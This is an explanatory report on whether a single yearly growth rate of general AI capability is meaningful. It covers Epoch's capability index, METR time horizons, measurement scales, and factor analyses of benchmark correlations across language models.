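# Whether one yearly growth rate of general AI capability is meaningful

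## What is a yearly growth rate of AI capability, and what must be true for it to mean something?

A yearly growth rate of AI capability is a single figure for how fast AI models in general are improving, such as points gained per year on an index or months per doubling. Forecasters extend these figures into the future, and commentators use them to judge whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Unlike population, which a census can count, capability has no agreed unit. Someone has to construct a scale before growth can be measured, so the meaning of the growth rate depends on how they construct it.

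### From test scores to an index

Researchers calculate growth rates of AI capability from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test AI models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school maths problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. One benchmark is enough for a crude growth rate. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many disciplines.

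A rate like that cannot last, since a score stops at 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch's data on three maths benchmarks show how much measured progress depends on the benchmark. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school competition. By August 2025 its successor GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. GSM8K alone would have shown almost no progress after GPT-4, while FrontierMath alone would have shown almost none before the middle of 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1%.

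The usual solution is to analyse many benchmarks together. Such a set is called a battery, and a single number computed from a model's scores on it is a composite index. The simplest composite is an average, but averages are misleading when models have taken different tests, as models from 2023 and 2026 mostly have. (A pupil who averages 80% on easy papers may be weaker than one who averages 60% on hard ones.) Index makers therefore often assume that each model has some amount of general capability, which explains its scores on whatever tests it takes, and they estimate that amount from the scores. A quantity like this, which analysts infer from the scores it is supposed to explain rather than observe directly, is called a latent trait. The assumption matters because the calculation produces a number for every model, whether or not there is a single general capability to measure.

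Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 after a collaboration with researchers at Google DeepMind. A statistical procedure estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together from the pattern of test results, so nobody sets difficulty by hand. Because all the data are fitted jointly, new results can slightly change the scores of old models. An early version used 1,123 test results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI stretched and shifted the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad underlying capability, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own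 field.

### Two rates and two pictures

To get a growth rate from an index, researchers plot each model's score against its release date, usually keeping only the models that set a record when they came out, and draw the best-fitting straight line. The slope of the line is the rate. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate a current rate of 14 ECI points a year. The line starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and runs through thirteen record-setters to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate for the earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

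Each step of the recipe involves a choice. Keeping only the record-setters gives the speed of the frontier, and the typical model may improve at a different speed. The rate also depends on where one line ends and the next begins. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break at April 2024 and got about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The choice of end point can matter more than either. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, where the line fitted two months earlier would have given about 168. GPT-5 had landed almost exactly on that line, so measuring from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 gives roughly 19 points a year. But 174 is at the top edge of the range where Epoch expected 90% of such models to fall, and Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point.

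The other headline rate comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. That is a little over three doublings a year, or about a factor of ten, so a horizon of one hour would become ten hours after one year and a hundred hours after two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart of these horizons with helping to set off calls for a slowdown of AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

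The ECI chart shows a straight line and the METR chart shows an exponential. Someone who saw only the ECI chart would probably conclude that AI has improved at a steady pace since late 2024, while someone who saw only the METR chart would probably conclude that progress is speeding up rapidly.

The two charts are nearly consistent, though. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months. The conversion is rough and more than a year old, so the remaining difference may mean little. But it is enough to show that whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the units on the vertical axis.

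### What a scale allows one to say

Measurement theory's standard way of sorting units into types goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens in the 1940s. Temperature is a good example because it fits all three types that matter here.

Someone without a thermometer can still rank three days from coldest to warmest. This ranking uses an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the days but no meaning to the size of the differences between them. On an ordinal scale of AI capability, we can say that one system is better than another, but "how much better" has no meaning.

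Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which means that the values are ordered and the steps between them are equal. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero was set at the freezing point of water for convenience. If AI capability is measured on an interval scale, we can say that it improved by the same amount in two different periods.

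The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it has equal steps and a true zero, the lowest possible temperature. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293 kelvins, so the second temperature is about 3.5% higher than the first. Saying that one AI system is *twice as capable* as another is meaningful only if capability is also measured on a ratio scale.

A rate in points per year needs at least an interval scale. If the scores only rank the models, we can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, as long as the ranking stays the same. The same releases could then lie on a straight line, a curve that bends upwards, or one that flattens out, and the data would give us no reason to prefer any of the three.

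Epoch AI claims that the ECI has equal steps, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it does not claim a true zero. Epoch says that a single ECI value and the absolute size of a slope are meaningless by themselves, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. For example, Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% above GPT-5's 150. If Epoch had set its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, Fable 5.2 would score 74, which is 48% above GPT-5. Neither percentage is informative about the models, because both depend on the choice of anchors. With either pair of anchors, however, the gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 (24 points) is 1.2 times the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (20 points). An interval scale therefore supports statements like "14 points a year, up from 6" but not "capability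 grew by 9% this year".

Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so ten hours is twice as long as five. But a model with double the time horizon is twice as capable only if ability is proportional to task length, and using hours as the unit does nothing to support that assumption. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's measure ties ability to an outside quantity that everybody understands, while Epoch's gives this up to combine many benchmarks into a less interpretable number.

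### Four conditions

A meaningful growth rate requires more than the right type of scale. For "14 points a year" to describe the growth of AI capability, models must differ mainly along one dimension, each point must represent the same amount of improvement, the scale must measure the same ability throughout, and the number must track something people care about.

**One dimension.** Suppose some models were good only at mathematics and others only at law. An index could still give each model a number, but its growth rate would depend on how many maths and law tests it included. Real models show mild signs of this problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, 166 to 164, but lower on the software benchmarks alone, 164 to 167. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, 6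 points above its software score, which is about five months of progress at the current rate. That gap is enough to change which model ranks first, but it is small compared with the roughly 40 points between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. If different abilities also improve at different speeds, the gaps between them will grow.

**Equal steps.** If a point is easier to gain at one level than at another, the measured rate will change as models pass through the easy stretch, even if nothing has changed in the laboratories. Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are increases by a factor of ten, so a chart that gives every factor of ten the same height shows them as equal achievements.

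**The scores must measure the same ability throughout.** Old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them. If the new ones test something else, the growth rate combines measurements of two different things. Scores can also become a less accurate measure of ability while the tests stay the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models. METR (2026) gives an example of how much a change of tests can affect the growth rate, with estimates from an old and a revised version of its time-horizon measurements. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so recent progress looked faster on the revised version. The new figure is just inside the old one's margin of error, so some of the shift could be noise.

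**The index must measure something people care about.** An index might meet all the other conditions and still measure only skill at benchmarks. It would then keep rising at its usual rate while models became hardly more useful in offices and laboratories. The writer Ramez Naam thinks something close to this is happening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from ECI scores, with the figures OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. The extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

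A gap of that size is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon literally, as the length of job a model can be given, but it is less of a problem for the growth rate. If benchmarks overstated real-world horizons by the same factor of 33 every year, the doubling time would still be exactly right, because the factor cancels. ErnestScribbler (2026) found something similar in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, after reworking METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A widening gap would distort the growth rate, and Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That evidence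 covers four months at one company, and the benchmark figure it is compared with is itself an extrapolation.

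## Do models that score well on one benchmark score well on the others?

In nearly every collection of benchmarks that researchers have analysed, models that score higher than others in mathematics also tend to score higher in programming, science questions and reading. A single-number index depends on this tendency. Researchers measure how strong it is, and how much of the variation in scores it doesn't explain, using two statistical methods that psychologists have long applied to intelligence tests.

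### The positive manifold

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern among tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery has a positive correlation. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect line, and 0 when one doesn't help predict the other.) Spearman proposed that all the tests depend on one general ability, plus something particular to each test.

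Human scores on different cognitive tests are reliably but moderately correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50.

AI benchmarks usually correlate more strongly than that. Epoch AI compared about fifteen benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a maths benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths benchmark. Some of these correlations are based on very few models, and pooling models from different years raises the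 correlations.

### Principal component analysis

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, which is too many to take in at a glance. Principal component analysis condenses them.

The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the models' scores differ. After rescaling, K benchmarks have a total variance of K.

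The analyst next finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could raise the variance.) This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Dividing the eigenvalue by K gives the component's share of the total variance. The analyst then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier components until there are K components.

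The calculation is easy to do by hand if all K benchmarks correlate with each other at the same positive value, r. No benchmark is special, so the best weights are equal, and each has to be 1/√K for the squares to add up to 1. The variance of the sum then has K terms equal to 1, one for each benchmark, and K(K − 1) terms equal to r, two for each pair. All of them are multiplied by the squared weight, 1/K:

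first eigenvalue = (K + K(K − 1)r) / K = 1 + (K − 1)r

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair among three benchmarks has a correlation of r = 0.8, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 2.6, and the first principal component accounts for 87% of the variance in standardized scores. If r = 0.4, the eigenvalue is 1.8 and the share is 60%.

The 60% figure can make the benchmarks seem more closely related than they are. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.4, the scores on one account for only 16% of the variance in the other (0.4 squared). Even if the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 33% of the total variance, because the three components would split it equally.

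### Factor analysis

The shares are inflated because component analysis summarises all the variance, including measurement noise and the quirks of individual benchmarks. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that, because the method makes no allowance for measurement error, the capabilities it produces fit the benchmarks at hand too closely and carry over poorly to new ones.

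Factor analysis makes that allowance. It starts from Spearman's idea and writes it as an equation for each benchmark:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark is tied to the factor. The remainder is specific to that benchmark and can reflect a special skill or luck. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. The analyst therefore looks for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for.

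In the example where every correlation is r, every loading is √r, so the factor accounts for a fraction of exactly r of the variance. The table compares the two methods for three benchmarks.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Eigenvalues | First component's share | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 87% | 80% |

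The gap between the last two columns is (1 − r)/K, so it shrinks as the number of benchmarks, K, grows. With twelve benchmarks and r = 0.8, it is under 2 percentage points. The choice of method therefore makes little difference to the estimated size of the general factor when there are many benchmarks.

The choice between factor analysis and component analysis matters more for the smaller dimensions. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran both methods on the same data and found that the results were only loosely similar beyond the largest dimension. They also compared each method's overall scores for 13 models with people's preferences between chatbots. The correlation was 0.73 for factor analysis and 0.28 for component analysis, but a plain average of the benchmark scores did better than both, at about 0.86.

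### How many factors are there?

A set of K benchmarks yields K components, most of which are noise. A traditional rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps the components with an eigenvalue above 1, since they account for more variance than a single benchmark does. But when the number of models is limited, unrelated benchmarks will correlate slightly by chance, which is enough to push some eigenvalues above 1.

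The psychologist John Horn proposed a stricter method, parallel analysis, in 1965. The analyst fills many tables of the same size as the real one with random numbers, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied parallel analysis to a July 2026 leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests under the same conditions. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu used. An entry is one model on one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

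The first eigenvalue was 9.53, and random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this test the battery has only one factor. The first component accounts for 79% of the variance (9.53/12). This is close to the toy example, where the formula for equal correlations gives 81% when r is 0.79.

### From three factors to one

The first factor analyses of language models found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Most of the models were from the GPT-3 generation, before ChatGPT. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the analysis found three factors: comprehension, which explained 33% of the variance; language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), which explained 31%; and reasoning, which explained 17%.

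The three factors were related but distinct. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain by a single general ability. However, 29 models is a very small sample for analysing 27 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

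Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and were left with 591 models and 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with typically 40 to 50% in test batteries given to humans.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Noise weakens correlations, and the AI tests had little of it because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow. It had no spatial tests, and its three composites of specialist and general knowledge measured practically the same thing, correlating with one another at 0.98 or more.

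Even in this battery, a model with only one factor fitted the correlations poorly, although parallel analysis had suggested a single factor. Ilić and Gignac got a good fit after they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed a few very similar tests to correlate more than the factors alone would explain.

More recent models look at least as one-dimensional. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, so the factor accounts for 59% of the variance on Humanity's Last Exam and 89% on GPQA Diamond. This result is not fully independent of Zhu's, since both studies took their scores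 from Artificial Analysis and share several benchmarks.

### Eight factors in the same kind of data?

Maimon and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, including everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning.

They set the number of factors with Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. Both choices make a high count likely. Kaiser's rule is very lenient for a table of 60 models and 44 benchmarks, because random numbers alone would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the largest around 3.

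They also required the eight factors to be uncorrelated with each other. With several factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the analyst has to choose among them. This choice, called rotation, can hide a general factor. Zhu points out that if the data contain a strong general factor, forcing the factors to be uncorrelated spreads its variance over all of them, so none looks general. Finding eight uncorrelated factors therefore doesn't rule out one dominant dimension.

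When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models and repeated the analysis, all eight factors came back almost unchanged, so they are not just noise. But some of them explain little of the variance on any benchmark. The highest positive loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so it accounts for about 14% of the variance on the benchmark most closely tied to it. On balance, the study is better evidence that models have recognisable strengths and weaknesses than that general capability does not exist.

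### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a component analysis of the data behind the ECI. Epoch included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the most similar models.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 among the twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks, so the component is close to a simple average. We would expect this if it measured general capability.

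Half is much less than the 79% in Zhu's data, probably in part because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. They include understanding videos, operating a computer by looking at the screen, and building factories in the video game Factorio, while Zhu's twelve benchmarks use only text. If every pair of Epoch's benchmarks were equally correlated, a share of one half would imply correlations of roughly 0.5, about the same as in human intelligence tests.

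The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining ones were consistent with noise. The second component had its largest positive weights on benchmarks of office work, computer use and Factorio, and its largest negative weights on tests of video understanding and visual prediction and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model therefore scores high on this component if it is better at acting on a computer than its general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

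A colleague of the analyst looked at the weights and said "it's Claude". The model scores supported this, since the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. This is the origin of the nickname "Claudiness".

A borderline result like this could be a fluke, but another result fits the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but not on software. Epoch AI also considers whether the first component reflects one underlying ability or many abilities that companies improve together, but the correlations alone would look much the same in both cases.

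### Why most of the variance is not all that matters

A general factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in benchmark scores leaves 25% unexplained. Variance is in squared units, and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so models typically deviate from the score their general capability predicts by half as much as they differ overall. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the factor accounts for 59%, the figure is nearly two thirds. Two models with the same general capability can therefore get clearly different scores on a particular benchmark. This hardly affects a comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because their general capabilities differ so much, but it may determine the choice between the two best models of the same month.

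Parallel analysis can also miss small dimensions that are real. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The main targets were four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in these scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, even though parallel analysis had found only one factor in the same data.

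The improvement is small and depends on the prediction method. It appeared with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Still, three factors also gave better linear predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information helps predict more than paid work.

A factor is also limited to the abilities that the battery tests. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for abilities that standard benchmarks miss by adapting three tests from neuropsychology. In the first, the model completes a grid of patterns (Raven's matrices). In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. In the third, it works out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. They gave the tests to ten models and compared the results with each model's average on eleven ordinary benchmarks.

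The combined score on the new tests correlated with that average at 0.86, so the general factor appears to extend to tasks unlike the usual ones. But the image version of the pattern grids correlated with the average at only 0.09. On this version, Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 49% of the grids, and GPT-5 solved 28%. Humans solve about 81%. With only ten models, these correlations are very uncertain. The true value behind the 0.09 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. If it is near zero, a model's general score would not help predict how well it does on these puzzles.

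Adding that one test to a battery of twelve would barely change the share of variance the general factor explains, because each benchmark would contribute only a thirteenth of the total. The share describes the average benchmark in the battery, and an ability that matters a great deal to users may have only one benchmark, or none.

Finally, if every model fails a benchmark completely, or every model gets full marks, the scores have no variance. Analysts have to leave that benchmark out because its correlation with the others can't be calculated. A set of benchmarks can therefore look almost perfectly one-dimensional while all the models tested lack the same important ability, and the general factor would not indicate whether that ability will arrive next year or in ten years.

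## Does the general factor depend on which benchmarks and models are chosen?

The general factor depends on both, because it is calculated from the correlations between benchmark scores across a set of models. Changing the set of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, scored models on the same six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multistep reasoning about short stories) correlated at about 0.5. Among 188 of those models, a subset weighted towards well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64. All fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlated positively in the full population, a pattern called a positive manifold, but six pairs had clearly negative correlations in the subset.

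### How progress over time can create a factor

Suppose that among models from the same year, a model that beats the others on one benchmark is no more likely to beat them on a second. Half the models in a sample come from 2023 and average 30 points on both benchmarks, and the other half come from 2025 and average 70 on both. The yearly averages have a standard deviation of 20, because each is 20 points from the overall average of 50. Within each year, scores have a standard deviation of 10.

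The variance of each benchmark is then 20² + 10² = 500. The two benchmarks move together only through the yearly averages, so their covariance is 20² = 400, and

correlation = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

With a dozen benchmarks like these, the first component would account for 82% of the variance, slightly more than the 79% in Zhu's real data. We would therefore see a large general factor even if the benchmarks had all improved for separate reasons.

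As one check, Zhu removed the time trend by predicting each benchmark's scores from release dates and repeating the factor analysis on what the dates didn't explain. Zhu measured the first factor's dominance by extracting three factors and calculating the first one's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. Removing the trend lowered this share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for the change from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each underlying model once, instead of once per setting, the share started at 90% and fell by 24 points. Zhu still found one factor using parallel analysis after adjusting for date.

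Model size, like time, can make scores on different tests rise together. Kearns argues that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is mostly a proxy for size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. According to Zhu's account of that work, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Newer and larger models really are better, and subtracting the trend removes that improvement too, so these adjustments don't separate real ability from fake ability. The adjusted figures measure only whether benchmark scores still correlate among models of the same date or size. So far they do, but less strongly than before the adjustment.

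### Has the general factor weakened since 2023?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the old ones.

The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, with the lowest share on GSM8K and the highest on GPQA Diamond. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's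 share fell to 77%. In the example with two unrelated benchmarks, removing the trend would have left no correlation, so these five benchmarks share much more than a rise over time.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, first on four benchmarks and then, where there were enough scores, with GPQA Diamond added.

| Period | Models (four benchmarks) | First component's share | Share with GPQA Diamond |
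|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked while every company took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and fell when companies began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

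The 64% figure can't support this because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for parallel analysis. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance.

The fall from 92% to 77% is only slightly better supported. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain it, because models within a period are only months apart. This argument is reasonable for the six months from April 2024, but the earlier period lasted thirteen months, which gave a shared trend more time to raise the correlations. Each figure also comes from only seven models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and notes that even with fifteen, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero.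 With seven models, the same formula gives about 0.41.

Adding GPQA Diamond makes the general factor look slightly weaker. The first component's share of the variance falls from 93%, based on the 22 models with complete scores without GPQA Diamond, to 90%. After removing the trend, it falls from 81% to 77%. Adding a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), lowers the share before removing the trend to 62%. But only nine models have all six scores, so the set of models changes along with the set of benchmarks.

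GPQA Diamond also makes the factor less stable. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and measured how far the component's weights turned at each step. On four benchmarks, they never turned by more than 0.6 degrees. On five, the addition of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned them by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this rotation the most consequential result, and takes it as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence in models has changed. That seems too strong. The rotation comes from a single model, and the old and new weights are still almost the same. (The cosine of the angle between them is 0.994, and it would be 1 if they were identical.)

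Another claimed change is a rise in the effective number of dimensions, which Krakauer reports went from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-benchmark battery as reasoning models arrived. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each component's share of the variance. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and 5 if five components have equal shares. However, the component shares published for all 19 models give only 1.2, so the rise is doubtful.

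Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer sees this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself makes the average negative. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, what remains of a model's scores must add up to about zero, so if one is above zero, others must be below it. If the remaining variances are equal, the average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The pattern within the correlations may still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated with each other, and so did GSM8K and HumanEval.

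The best-supported result is that one dimension dominates. Krakauer ran parallel analysis on seven combinations of benchmarks and periods. Only the first component ever passed, and it passed every time, including within single periods. It is still unclear whether the dominant dimension has weakened, and these samples are too small to settle the question.

### What happens among models of similar ability?

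Pooling models from different years raises the correlations between benchmark scores, while studying only the best models lowers them. Psychologists call the second effect range restriction. For instance, entrance exam results predict grades poorly at a selective university, partly because applicants with low results weren't admitted.

Suppose a real general ability contributes a standard deviation of 20 points to models' scores on each of two benchmarks, and skills specific to each benchmark add a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the benchmarks is then 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. Among a group of strong models where general ability contributes a standard deviation of only 10, the correlation falls to 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. In a group where it contributes 5, the correlation is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. The correlation falls because the models in these groups differ less in general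 ability, even though that ability is just as real and affects the benchmarks in the same way.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures this effect in real data. On the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, keeping only the top half of 458 models raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.88 to 2.86. Doing the same with 295 models on twelve benchmarks raised it from 2.11 to 4.80, which is equivalent to the typical correlation falling from about 0.65 to 0.37. Part of the fall comes from selecting models by their average score, because a model near the cut-off that is weak on one benchmark must be strong on another to be kept.

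Wang also analysed a much broader set of 31 benchmarks covering coding, images, writing and other areas. This set had 7.12 effective dimensions for all models and 5.71 for the top half, so the number fell here instead of rising. However, the set had only 49 models, and halving such a small sample limits how many dimensions can appear.

Range restriction only partly explains the pattern among strong models. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by average score and analysed them in groups of 500. The effective number of dimensions was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for fairly strong models, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that the best models come from developers with different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions, while the models just below them are small variations on one another.

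This also makes Krakauer's result harder to interpret. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods with seven models each. If the later models were closer together in general ability, the first component's share of the variance would fall even if no model had specialised.

### How the choice of benchmarks changes the factor

A battery can produce a large first component by testing the same thing several times. Suppose four of its six benchmarks test maths and correlate at 0.95 with each other, while the other two, law and vision, are uncorrelated with everything else. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85, so the first component accounts for 64% of the variance, although it measures only maths. The weights would reveal the problem, since they would be zero for law and vision. A general factor is more convincing when very different benchmarks have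 similar weights.

Many benchmarks are near-duplicates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the effective number of dimensions, but it moved the top model to fourth place. Labels are a poor guide to how much benchmarks overlap. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, yet their average correlation is 0.95, and maths and physics correlate at 0.99. BigCodeBench covers only practical programming, but about eight of its components are stronger than chance would produce.

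Leaving out a kind of ability can make the factor look more general than it is. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, because including it would have reduced the number of complete entries from 96 to at most 66. None of the studies described so far tested physical skills, such as folding laundry. Zhu's first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 on twelve benchmarks, which is 79% of the variance. Adding six tests of physical skill that were unrelated to those twelve would lower that share to 53% (9.53/18) for the same models, even if the six tests correlated perfectly with each other. A figure like 79% therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the analyst included, and nobody has a list of all abilities to sample from.

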